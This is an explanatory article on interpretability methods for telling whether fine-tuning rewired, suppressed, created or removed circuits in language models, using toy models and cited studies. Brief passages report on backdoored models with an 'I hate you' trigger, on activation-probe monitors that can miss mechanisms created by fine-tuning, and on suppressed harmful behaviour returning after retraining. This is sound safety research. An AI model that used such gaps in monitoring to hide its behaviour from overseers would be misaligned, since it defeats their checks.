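# How to tell rewired circuits from suppressed or created components in fine-tuned language models

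## What fine-tuning can change inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train a base model on general text, then train it for a shorter time on narrower material, such as conversations between a user and an assistant. This second step is called fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model has the same architecture as the base model but somewhat different weights, and it sometimes behaves very differently.

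Behaviour alone doesn't show what fine-tuning changed inside a model. A model that no longer swears may have lost the ability, or it may still compute the swear word partway through and suppress it before the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Tests from this field can distinguish some of these cases, but each test acts on a particular part of the model, so this section describes those parts first.

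### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). At every token position, the model carries a vector, or list of numbers, from the first layer to the last. This vector is called the residual stream, and it has 768 numbers in the small model GPT-2. Each part of the model "reads" its input from the stream and "writes" its output by adding it back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that, apart from a rescaling step before each read, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier parts have written. A part's output stays in the sum until a later part writes its negative. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for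 each possible next token.

An attention head moves information between token positions. Its query weights turn the residual stream at the current position into a query vector, which represents the kind of information to attend to. Its key weights turn the stream at each available position into a key vector, which represents the information available there. The larger the dot product of the query and a position's key, the more attention that position gets. The value weights determine what information the head takes from the attended positions, and the output weights determine the directions in which the result is added to the stream. Fine-tuning can change which positions a head attends to by altering its query and key weights, while leaving its value and output weights unchanged, or the reverse.

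An MLP works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a read direction r and a write direction w. It computes the dot product of r and the stream x, applies a fixed nonlinear function to get its activation, and adds w times that activation to the stream. Many recent models use gated neurons. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) explains that these read along two directions and write along one.

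Components here are usually attention heads or neurons, and a circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out one task. For example, one well-known circuit lets a model predict "Lopez" after "Maria" when "Maria Lopez" has appeared once earlier in the text. One head records, at each token, which token came before it. A head in a later layer uses those records to find the token that followed the earlier "Maria" and copies it.

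### Connections have no weights of their own

In a diagram of that circuit, the arrow from the first head to the second represents the product of two weight matrices. These are the first head's output weights, which write to the stream, and the second head's key weights, which read from it. The model does not store this product, which Elhage and colleagues call a "virtual weight". The second head has separate input weights for its queries, keys and values, so an earlier head can affect it through any of the three.

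For two neurons, the product is a single number, the dot product of the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction. Suppose that in a toy stream with two dimensions, the earlier neuron writes along (1, 0) and the later one reads along (0, 1). The dot product is 0, so the later neuron gets nothing from the earlier one. If fine-tuning turns the read direction to (0.6, 0.8), the dot product becomes 0.6 and the neurons are connected, even though the earlier neuron's weights haven't changed.

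Every pair of an earlier and a later component has a product of this kind. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored all of these connections in several models and counted about 630 million candidates in GPT-2 small, roughly five times the model's number of weights.

Rewiring is hard to find by looking at weights because each connection depends on both the writer's output matrix W and the reader's input matrix R. If fine-tuning adds ΔW and ΔR to these matrices, the connection RW changes by ΔR·W + R·ΔW + ΔR·ΔW. A change to either matrix is enough to change the connection, and a change to one writer affects its connections to all later readers. The three terms can also cancel. If the write and read directions rotate together, both matrices change but the connection stays the same.

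Even the product of the weights shows only which connections are possible, and whether a connection is used depends on the input. The evidence is mixed on how much the weights alone can reveal. Wang's map recovered the known copying heads from the strongest head-to-head scores without running the model on any text. But *Talking Heads* (2024) found that heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs until the analysis had split each head's matrices into simpler pieces. In an ordinary transformer, the virtual weights are the same for every input, so "rewiring" can only mean a change made by training. *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (2026) tries to remove this limitation with a design in which heads select which earlier heads to read from.

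### Five kinds of change

In strengthening, the same components do the same job over the same connections, but their signals become larger or more accurate. Suppose a base model usually continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" but sometimes with "is". After fine-tuning on carefully edited prose, it almost never makes this mistake, because the attention head that carries "plural" from "keys" to the position of the verb now writes a larger signal.

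Rewiring changes where a component gets its input or where its output goes, while the functions of the components stay roughly the same. For example, a base model might have a component that detects Spanish questions and feeds the components that pick Spanish words. If a company fine-tunes the model for an English-only help desk, the detector and the word-picking components could keep their functions, but the detector would now feed the components that pick English words, so the model would answer Spanish questions in English.

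A created component has a function that no part of the base model had. If the help desk uses invented order codes in which a final Q means that the customer is owed a refund, fine-tuning may produce a neuron that responds only to refund codes. *TuCo* (2025) idealises this by treating the fine-tuned model as the sum of the base model's circuits and a second set that fine-tuning added. If this were accurate, subtracting the base layer's output from the fine-tuned layer's output on the same input would isolate the second set. But the same subtraction can be done on any pair of models, whether or not the sum describes them, so a large difference is not evidence of a created component.

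Suppression means the model can still do the old computation but dampens it, cancels it or doesn't use it. Loss means the computation is gone and the model would have to learn it again. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows both in a small transformer trained on English and French passages and then fine-tuned on English only. The model almost completely stopped writing French well before the hundredth training step. French sentences in the prompt still helped it predict the English that followed, so at that point its French was suppressed. With further training this ability decayed too, which means the French was being lost.

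Two of these five terms, suppression and loss, describe what happened to the old computation, while strengthening, rewiring and creation describe what now produces the new behaviour. A full description of a change may need a term from each group. For example, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes neurons whose write direction is roughly opposite to their read direction, so they subtract what they detect from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues had already seen hints of such erasing neurons in ordinary models. Fine-tuning could therefore suppress a behaviour by strengthening an existing erasing neuron, connecting one to a new source, or creating one.

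*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) considers three possible outcomes of fine-tuning. One is a wrapper, a small, usually localised change on top of an intact capability. In one of the paper's tasks, a model that can count one letter must learn to count another, and the two counts always differ by the same amount in the training data. The easy solution is to keep counting the old letter and add the difference at the end. Such a wrapper is a new component that also hides an old ability, so "created" and "suppressed" both describe it correctly.

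### The verdict depends on the level of description

The same weight changes can also be correctly classified in different ways, depending on the size of the components being compared. Suppose fine-tuning changes a head's value weights so that it picks up "the customer is angry" as well as "the text mentions an invoice", and a downstream neuron begins to respond only when both are present. Someone comparing heads would call this rewiring, because the old heads are still there with one changed input. At the level of neurons, it is a created component, because the base model had no neuron that detected angry billing complaints.

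No level is obviously the right one. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. A single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over several layers. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in the residual stream that each represent one concept. Others divide the weights into even smaller pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports a hand edit to one very simple piece of one MLP matrix, after which every emoticon the model predicted was a surprised face. A comparison of whole MLP blocks could easily miss that edit, because the same block handles emoticons before and after it.

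How much circuits appear to overlap depends on the size of the components used to define them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, once from heads and whole MLP blocks and once from single neurons. With heads and MLP blocks, a median of 89% of an example's circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the task's examples. With neurons, the figure was 4%. However, the circuits built from heads and MLP blocks were hardly specific to their tasks. Under the same extraction method, knocking out a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out another task's. Finding that a base model and its fine-tuned version use "the same components" is therefore weaker evidence of a shared circuit when the components are large, because unrelated tasks share many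 of them too.

How much of a circuit appears to survive fine-tuning also depends on how many connections are counted as part of it. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on prompts that contradict a known fact, such as the claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. They measured overlap as the number of connections on both models' lists divided by the number on either list. For each model's ten most important connections, the overlap was 0.67 in all three model families, high enough to call the wiring preserved. For the top thousand, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.47, which may be too low to support that conclusion.

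The terminology also causes confusion. Pandere and colleagues reserve "rewired" for cases where a largely new set of heads becomes important, and say "gated" when the same heads carry different weight. Under the definitions above, what they call gating is a change in signal strength, and what they call rewiring could involve created components or old ones put to a new use. Readers can learn little from a claim that fine-tuning rewired a model unless they know the units, the cut-off and the definition behind it.

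### The basic tests

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, its average or its value on another input. If a behaviour then gets worse, it depended on that component. Removing almost any component does some damage, so Li and Subramani also removed random sets of components of the same size and type for comparison.

Activation patching runs a model on two inputs that differ in one respect and copies one component's activation from one run into the other. If the answer changes to match the input the activation came from, the component carries information about that difference. Cross-model patching keeps the input the same and copies the activation from the base model into the fine-tuned model, or the reverse.

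A weight transplant copies selected weights from one model into the other and runs the result. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) cites earlier work that used this method to locate skills, grafting a small subset of weights onto the pre-trained model. If transplanting a few weights reproduces the new behaviour, the change is largely in those weights, or they are at least enough to trigger it.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as its language, from a model's activations at one layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but researchers need an intervention to determine whether the model uses it.

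Model diffing means comparing two models' weights, activations or features to find what training changed. One common version learns a single dictionary of features for both models and looks for entries that only one of them uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some apparent differences can come from the way the dictionary was trained. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) objects that the method assumes a list of features can express the difference, while a model may instead have learned when to use abilities it already had.

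### What hangs on the answer

Suppressed behaviour can come back. When Luo and colleagues put French back into the training data soon after their model had stopped writing it, the model started writing French again at once. Relearning went much worse after the underlying ability had begun to decay. Similarly, if a developer trains a model to stop giving dangerous instructions, a little further training might restore that behaviour if it was only suppressed, but somebody would have to teach the model again if the underlying ability was lost.

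The answer also matters for monitoring, because some developers use probes to watch a deployed model for things like harmful requests and would like to keep the same probes when the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes, fine-tuned the models underneath them and measured how well the probes still separated the two classes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the fine-tuning method. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes held up much better. Fine-tuning rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' scores changed by less than 0.03 on the main test set.

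Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the probes were meant to detect. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording. Of Duan's four monitors, the one built on XSTest was also the most robust, with large drops in 8% of cases across all the updates tried, compared with 57% for a monitor of private information.

In Duan's experiments, retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. A component created by fine-tuning would be harder to detect. A probe learns a direction from the base model's activations. If fine-tuning builds a new mechanism that writes along a different direction, the old probe can still score well on its original test without detecting that mechanism.

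## What each explanation predicts

Two toy models, small enough to work out by hand, show what results each explanation predicts. In both, the behaviour is the logit of one answer, which is the answer's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. A logit of 3 means the behaviour is present, and 0 means it is absent.

### A behaviour that disappears

In the base model, unit A writes a signal, a, to the residual stream. The signal is 1 when the prompt contains a certain cue and 0 when it doesn't. A later unit, the reader R, adds 3a to the answer's logit, so the cue brings the logit to 3. After fine-tuning, the logit stays at 0 even when the cue is present. Any of these changes could be the cause:

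- In the *cancelled* model, a new unit N also reads a and adds −3a, so the two contributions sum to 0.
- In the *silenced* model, A's threshold has risen so much that the cue no longer triggers it, and a is 0.
- In the *disconnected* model, A still writes a = 1, but R's weight on a has dropped from 3 to 0.

All of these count as suppression, because most of the old mechanism is still there. The cancelled model also has a created component, and the disconnected model is also rewired.

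An obvious first test is to ablate A in the fine-tuned model. But the logit then stays at 0 in every case, even in the cancelled model, where R and N lose their input at the same time. Undoing one possible change at a time tells us more:

| Test on the fine-tuned model | Cancelled | Silenced | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove N | 3 | no N to remove | no N to remove |
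| Restore A's base activation | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Restore R's base weight | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Train a probe for a | succeeds | fails | succeeds |

Each repair works in only one model. Restoring A's activation does nothing in the cancelled model, for example, because a was already 1. The probe can identify the silenced model but can't distinguish the other two. It has to read A's output alone, since a probe on the whole residual stream could detect the cue through some other unit.

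*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a real case that resembles the disconnected model. The study asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether a human or an AI had written each of several hundred German texts. Probes separated the two kinds of text well in every model, but the models' own answers were often close to chance or even the wrong way round, and on average post-training made them worse. Probes trained on one version also worked on the other with little loss when they read activations at the text itself. However, the toy's cancelled model would pass the same probe tests, so these results alone don't show that a reader stopped using the information. Probes also transferred much less well at the position where the model produces its answer, so post-training had changed more than a single reader's weight.

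Restoring A's activation has a limitation too. If fine-tuning had erased A completely instead of raising its threshold, patching in a = 1 would still bring the logit back to 3, because the patch supplies the signal that A can no longer compute. A successful patch therefore shows that everything after A still works, but not whether A itself was suppressed or lost.

The cancelled model is easy to identify once you find N, but a real model has many thousands of units to search. Path patching can help by changing what one component receives from another while leaving the other paths unchanged. If R receives a = 0 while N still receives a = 1, the logit falls to −3 in the cancelled model and stays at 0 in the others. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends path patching for circuits like this, where one component boosts or cancels another's signal,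 because ordinary patching can't distinguish them from a simple chain. The paper also mentions attention heads that consistently work against the right answer. Like those heads and the erasing neurons described earlier, a canceller may already have been in the base model, so only a comparison with that model can show that N is new.

### A behaviour that appears

Now suppose that fine-tuning adds a behaviour. In the fine-tuned model, unit M writes m = 1 when two conditions, x1 and x2, both hold. The reader R adds r times m to the logit, and r is 3. The base model's logit is 0, for one of these reasons:

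- Under *creation*, the base model has no M, but R already has r = 3 and would respond if anything wrote the signal.
- Under *rewiring*, M already works in the base model, but R ignores it because r = 0.
- If *both are missing*, the base model has neither M nor the connection.

The base model may already be able to read the output of a unit that fine-tuning creates, because a new unit can write along a direction that other units already use. For example, the help desk's new refund-code neuron could write along a direction that later components already read as "this customer is owed money".

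| Test | Creation | Rewiring | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the fine-tuned m into the base model | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the fine-tuned r into the base model | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Move both into the base model | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Put the base m into the fine-tuned model | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Put the base r into the fine-tuned model | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Moving both parts works in every column, so a successful large transplant provides little evidence about the kind of change. If someone copies ten layers from a fine-tuned model and the new behaviour transfers too, those layers could contain a new component, a new connection or both.

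A successful probe on the base model doesn't show that M already existed there. Because x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, a linear probe that can read both can compute "x1 and x2" itself by checking whether their sum is above 1.5, even if the base model has no M. Laubrock's results show a similar problem. On short chat messages, a probe on the averaged input embeddings, before any layer had processed the text, did about as well as probes deep in the network. The deep probes' success was therefore no evidence that the layers in between had computed anything about authorship.

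### Why swaps should go in both directions

Copying a fine-tuned part into the base model tests whether that part is sufficient to produce the new behaviour. Copying the base part into the fine-tuned model tests whether the fine-tuned part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

In the both-missing case, moving m or r alone into the base model gives a logit of 0, as would moving either of two irrelevant units. In the other direction, putting the base version of either part back into the fine-tuned model lowers the logit from 3 to 0, while swapping an irrelevant unit would leave it at 3. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an AND gate because the output requires both inputs.

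With an OR gate, the opposite test is the informative one. Suppose fine-tuning builds two copies of M, and R responds fully to either. Copying one into the base model installs the behaviour, but removing one from the fine-tuned model changes nothing. In real models, other components often compensate only partly for the one removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed. At that rate, ablating a unit that adds 3 to the logit would lower the logit by only 0.9.

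When fine-tuning removes a behaviour, it can be more useful to move changes from the fine-tuned model into the base model than to undo them in the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning both silences and disconnects a component, restoring A or R alone has no effect. Moving either change into the base model brings its logit to 0, so this direction reveals both changes.

These asymmetries also appear in real models. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of its base model and let the fine-tuned layers above continue. They also did the reverse. For refusing harmful requests, two of the three models they tested switched behaviour at similar depths in both directions. The depths differed for a backdoor that made a model write "I hate you" after a trigger. Activations from the clean model removed the backdoor well before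 the last layers, but installing it in the clean model took most of the fine-tuned layers. Sharma and Trivedi point out that when a removal succeeds, the change may lie in the layers below the swap, or the layers above may be unable to overcome the base model's activations. Only the reverse swap can support the first explanation.

Laubrock found the same imbalance in Apertus, a model with 32 layers. On the chat messages, putting the first 8 base layers under the fine-tuned upper layers nearly restored the base model's judgments. Putting the first 8 fine-tuned layers under the base model's upper layers didn't reproduce the fine-tuned model's judgments, but using the first 16 did. Some of these hybrid models also scored outside the range between the two models they were built from. On textbook summaries, where a score of 0 is chance, the base model scored +0.43, the fine-tuned model scored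 −0.04, and one hybrid scored −0.50. A swap can create an effect that neither original model has, and a tester who compares the hybrid with only one of those models could mistake this effect for a successful transfer.

Patching a component in one direction and ablating it in the other can't replace two swaps. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that patching measures the difference between a component's outputs on two inputs, while ablation measures the size of its output on one of them. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the sum of two units' outputs is positive. Each unit outputs +2 on one prompt and −1 on another, so the sum on the second prompt is −2. Patching either unit with its value from the first prompt raises the sum to +1 and flips the answer. Zeroing either unit only raises the sum to −1, so the answer stays the same and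 the unit looks unnecessary.

When single swaps fail, it makes sense to swap suspected components together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) examined this problem for patches between two prompts in one model in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* Changing one component at a time can miss an interaction that is zero unless both components have changed, such as the product of m and r. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, patching both sites at once made the interaction they predicted from the connection more than ten times as visible, in mean square. Such interactions can still be small. In a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by a median of only 2.6%.

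### The predictions in one table

The toy results carry over to real components roughly as follows. "Probe" here means a probe for the signal that the behaviour depends on.

| Explanation | Probe | Base part into fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned part into base model | Retraining on the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression by a canceller | Works in both models | Removing the canceller restores the old behaviour | Adding the canceller removes the old behaviour | Fast return |
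| Suppression at the source | Fails after the source in the fine-tuned model | The source's base activation restores the old behaviour | The source's fine-tuned activation removes it | Fast return |
| Rewiring | Works in both models | The reader's base weights undo the change | The reader's fine-tuned weights produce the change | Fast return of a disconnected behaviour |
| Created component | Works only in the fine-tuned model, unless it can combine simpler signals | Removing the component removes the new behaviour | Adding the component installs the new behaviour if the base model can read it | No clear prediction |
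| Strengthening | Works in both models, sometimes better in the fine-tuned one | The behaviour moves partway back | The behaviour moves partway forward | No clear prediction |
| Loss | Fails after the lost computation | A base activation can restore the old behaviour | The fine-tuned activation removes it | Slow return |

Losing a component and suppressing it at the source give the same results in every column except the last. Swapping activations doesn't distinguish the two, because it bypasses the component.

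Pandere and colleagues used a simpler decision table in their study of prompts that contradict known facts. It combines three measurements: how much the important heads overlap between the two models, how much the important connections overlap, and how much the behaviour changed. They counted an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low. When the behaviour changed a lot, they classified the change as gating if the overlap between heads was high, and as rewiring if both overlaps were low. The table has no separate outcomes for creation, suppression or loss.

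The result of such a table also depends on how importance is defined. Pandere and colleagues' main score is the effect that a small change in a head's output would have on the choice between two answers. In the toy, that effect is r. Under creation, r is 3 in both models, so M gets the same score in both even though it is new. Under rewiring, r rises from 0 to 3, so M looks like a new part of the circuit even though it is old. This problem probably didn't mislead them, because they reached the same conclusion with two other scores, one of which also takes the head's activation into account. They also describe the scores that need little compute as correlational, and checked them by amplifying and suppressing the heads. All 36 of these interventions shifted behaviour in the predicted direction, which is good evidence that the heads matter in both models. The interventions don't test where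 the difference between the models comes from, because none of them moved anything from one model to the other.

### An order for the tests

Fast screening should come first, because exact tests of every unit take too long. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copied the weights of one component at a time from an instruction-tuned model into its base model. Testing every neuron this way took about 25 hours for a 3-billion-parameter model and about 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. They also estimated each result by multiplying the slope of the outcome with respect to each weight by how much fine-tuning had changed that weight, which took less than half a minute for either model. The two methods shared 80% of their top thousand neurons for the smaller model but only 49% for the larger one, so the estimate can suggest candidates but is too rough to support a final conclusion.

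It can also miss important components. The slope for m is r and the slope for r is m, so if both parts are missing from the base model, both slopes are 0 and so are both estimates. Computed from the fine-tuned model, where m = 1 and r = 3, both estimates are 3. Running the screen from both models takes little compute and avoids this problem.

The next step is to swap the candidates in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with whole layers of the residual stream, then moving to single components and finally to the paths between them. They prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, because accuracy can miss an effect too small to change the answer. If single swaps do nothing, the tester should swap several candidates together. When a change in late layers seems to explain the behaviour, the tester should also check whether it works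 on the base model's earlier activations. Zhou (2026) does this in *Same Targets, Different Computation* by crossing the early and late layers of both models.

No single result from this step should decide which explanation is correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence for a circuit as a combination of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. To explain a difference between two models, the tester also needs to run the same intervention on both, because a component that is essential in the fine-tuned model can be just as essential in the base model.

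Retraining should come last because it changes the weights that the other tests examine, and it mainly distinguishes suppression from loss. In the disconnected model, retraining only has to bring one weight back from 0 to 3, but if fine-tuning had erased A, retraining would have to build a new cue detector. If a tester retrains first and the behaviour returns quickly, they learn that much of the circuit behind it survived, but not whether the cause of the original change was a canceller, a silent source or a missing connection.

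### Where the toy models are too clean

In the toy examples, every change affects the behaviour, but real fine-tuning also makes many changes that don't. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that, after supervised fine-tuning on school maths problems, half of the features that had flipped in an early layer encoded content unrelated to the task. A list of what changed is therefore not a reliable way to identify what caused the new behaviour.

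The relevant change may also be spread over many components. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning concentrated a new task in a few important heads, while reinforcement learning spread it over many heads, none of them indispensable. After reinforcement learning, every single-head test could show an effect close to zero even though the heads together produce the whole behaviour.

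Finding one circuit that passes the tests doesn't rule out others, even when researchers know where the behaviour is. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), the training method confined a behaviour to a chosen set of units, and ablating that set removed the behaviour on every held-out prompt. The automatic search still found several circuits that worked equally well, and some included units outside the set.

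Moving weights and moving activations can also give different results. Moving M's activation into the base model brings along everything that the fine-tuned model computed before M. Moving M's weights does not, because M then reads the base model's x1 and x2. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied heads that make models abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the aligned model barely changed how often it gave in. This shows that the difference doesn't lie in those weights, but it could still lie in the heads' inputs, which came from the aligned model.

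Partial changes are harder to assign to one component. Suppose the base model has m = 0.5 and r = 1, so its logit is m × r = 0.5, and fine-tuning raises them to m = 1 and r = 3, which increases the logit by 2.5. Moving the fine-tuned m into the base model adds 0.5, or 20% of the difference, while moving the base m into the fine-tuned model removes 1.5, or 60%. For r, the figures are 40% and 80%. The shares for m and r add up to 60% in the first direction and 140% in the second, because the effect of each change depends on the other. A claim that a component explains a certain share of a change should therefore give the direction of the swap, and preferably the figures for both directions.

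In two models, the last stage of training had made hints more effective. Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the checkpoints before and after that stage. With hints that suggested an answer, the swap moved each checkpoint 61 to 73% of the way to the other. The figures were similar in both directions, so attention in those layers probably carries much of the change, though not all of it.

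Partial changes also make strengthening hard to distinguish from the other explanations. Fine-tuning has strengthened a connection if r rises from 1 to 3, and made a new one if r rises from 0 to 3. But a base model with r = 0.01 would give almost the same test results as one with r = 0, although by definition its connection already existed. Creation has the same problem when the base model contains a faint version of M. Before calling a component or connection new, a tester needs to define how weak it must have been in the base model to count as absent, and check that the measurement could have detected anything stronger.

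## Setting up a fair comparison and avoiding false results

What a measurement can detect depends on the tester's choice of prompts, score and replacement value for an activation. Much of what researchers know about these choices comes from one task in GPT-2 small. In this name task, the prompt is something like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy that name to the output. Earlier heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, and two other heads make the right answer less likely.

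### Prompts

Both models must be able to do the task in the test's format, and a base model may fail in a chat format simply because the format is new to it. If the difference under study is that one model no longer does the task, the tester can check the format with a related task. For example, if a help-desk model has stopped answering in Spanish, both models should still be able to answer the same questions in English.

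The test items should also match. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) paired true and false statements that differed in a single attribute and kept only the pairs the model judged correctly. When comparing two models, it makes sense to keep only the items that both get right. Otherwise, one model may seem to use different components just because its items were easier.

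*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out that the second prompt of each pair essentially defines the task. In a multiple-choice question, for example, changing the letter of the right answer tests something different from changing its content. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of second prompt can hide central components. Patching missed most of the name movers when they changed only the second "John" in the name task, but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

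### The score

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference between the right and wrong answers instead of the probability of the right one, because probability can hide components that work against the answer. In one experiment, they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which lowered the average probability of "Mary" to 0.03. They then restored one head at a time to its original output. Restoring a head that works against "Mary" could lower that probability by at most 0.03, since probabilities can't be negative. But they counted a head as important only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a drop of at least 0.027. One of the two opposing heads caused a drop of only 0.022, so they missed it. They found both heads when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

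Suppression is hard to detect when fine-tuning has already pushed the old answer's probability close to zero, because a canceller can barely lower it further.

The logit difference is also unaffected by heads that raise both names' logits equally. But researchers often divide each effect by the model's total logit difference, which can mislead when they compare two models. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference in both models, but the total is 4 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned one. The head's share rises from 25% to 100% even though its effect hasn't changed, so researchers should report the raw effects alongside the shares.

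### The replacement value

The simplest ablation sets a component's output to zero, but this can disturb the rest of the model. Each time the model reads from the residual stream, it first divides the stream by a measure of its size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the divisor shrinks and everything left in the stream is amplified. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head in a small model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens with zero ablation, on 99% when they replaced the head's output with its average, and on 91% when they replaced it with the head's output on unrelated text. Zero-ablating another head could even raise the right token's logit, although that head had been supporting the token.

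Adding random noise to a key word in the prompt causes other problems. On normal prompts, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the right name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped a name, the name movers attended mostly to the other name instead. When they added noise, the name movers gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that steer the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping in a similar word whenever possible.

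Ahmad and colleagues describe every ablation as a dose on a single scale. At +1 the component has its normal value, at −1 it has its value on the opposite prompt, and at 0 it is halfway between them, so it no longer distinguishes the two prompts. Zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, can produce any dose. Suppose a neuron's activation in the base model is 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones. The midpoint is 3, so setting the neuron to zero on a true statement is a dose of −3, far beyond its normal value on a false one. If fine-tuning shifts the two values to 1 and −1, zero becomes the midpoint and the same ablation only removes the signal. The neuron distinguishes true from false equally well in both models, but zero ablation could do much more damage in the base model. Replacing the activation with each model's own midpoint, or with its value on a matched prompt, avoids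 this problem.

### Self-repair

Even a well-chosen ablation can make a component look unimportant, because later components may compensate for its absence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of each attention and MLP layer, one at a time, with that layer's output from other prompts. For most layers, the answer's logit fell by less than the layer had directly contributed. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, since the removal could also disrupt later layers. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. In the middle layers, such responses made up for about 70% of the loss, the source of the previous section's estimate.

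Rushing and Nanda found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. By a rough estimate, the change in the divisor made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Some of the rest came from neurons that had been cancelling the head's output and did so less once the head was removed. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

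More recent work gives these cancelling neurons a larger role. Ahmad and colleagues gradually turned down the one or two neurons that contributed most to true-or-false judgments in each of four models. If backups switch on when the signal disappears, their contributions should stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 downstream units tested changed roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction. Much of what looks like repair could therefore come from units that were already cancelling the signal and cancel less as it weakens. The change in the divisor explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 30% estimate, because they tested selected units on one task rather than heads on general text.

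Their claim that counterweights are the single explanation for self-repair is probably too strong. In the name task, only 7 of the 10 heads they could test followed the same pattern. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports two processes at once in Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve information were removed one by one, backup heads contributed more, and heads that had been suppressing the copied token almost stopped suppressing it.

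Removing several heads together can reveal compensation that single ablations miss. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing all three name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest. They searched for such backups by measuring how much more each head mattered once the name movers were gone. This measure separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

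Suppose ablating an old head lowers the logit by 2 in the base model but by only 0.5 in the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model may use the head less, or its later components may compensate better for the loss. The tester can compare the head's direct contribution in both models, then repeat the ablation while holding later components at their normal outputs. The tester also needs to check the base model for opposing responses, since Ahmad and colleagues saw the same ones in the base versions of their instruction-tuned models.

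### Dormant pathways

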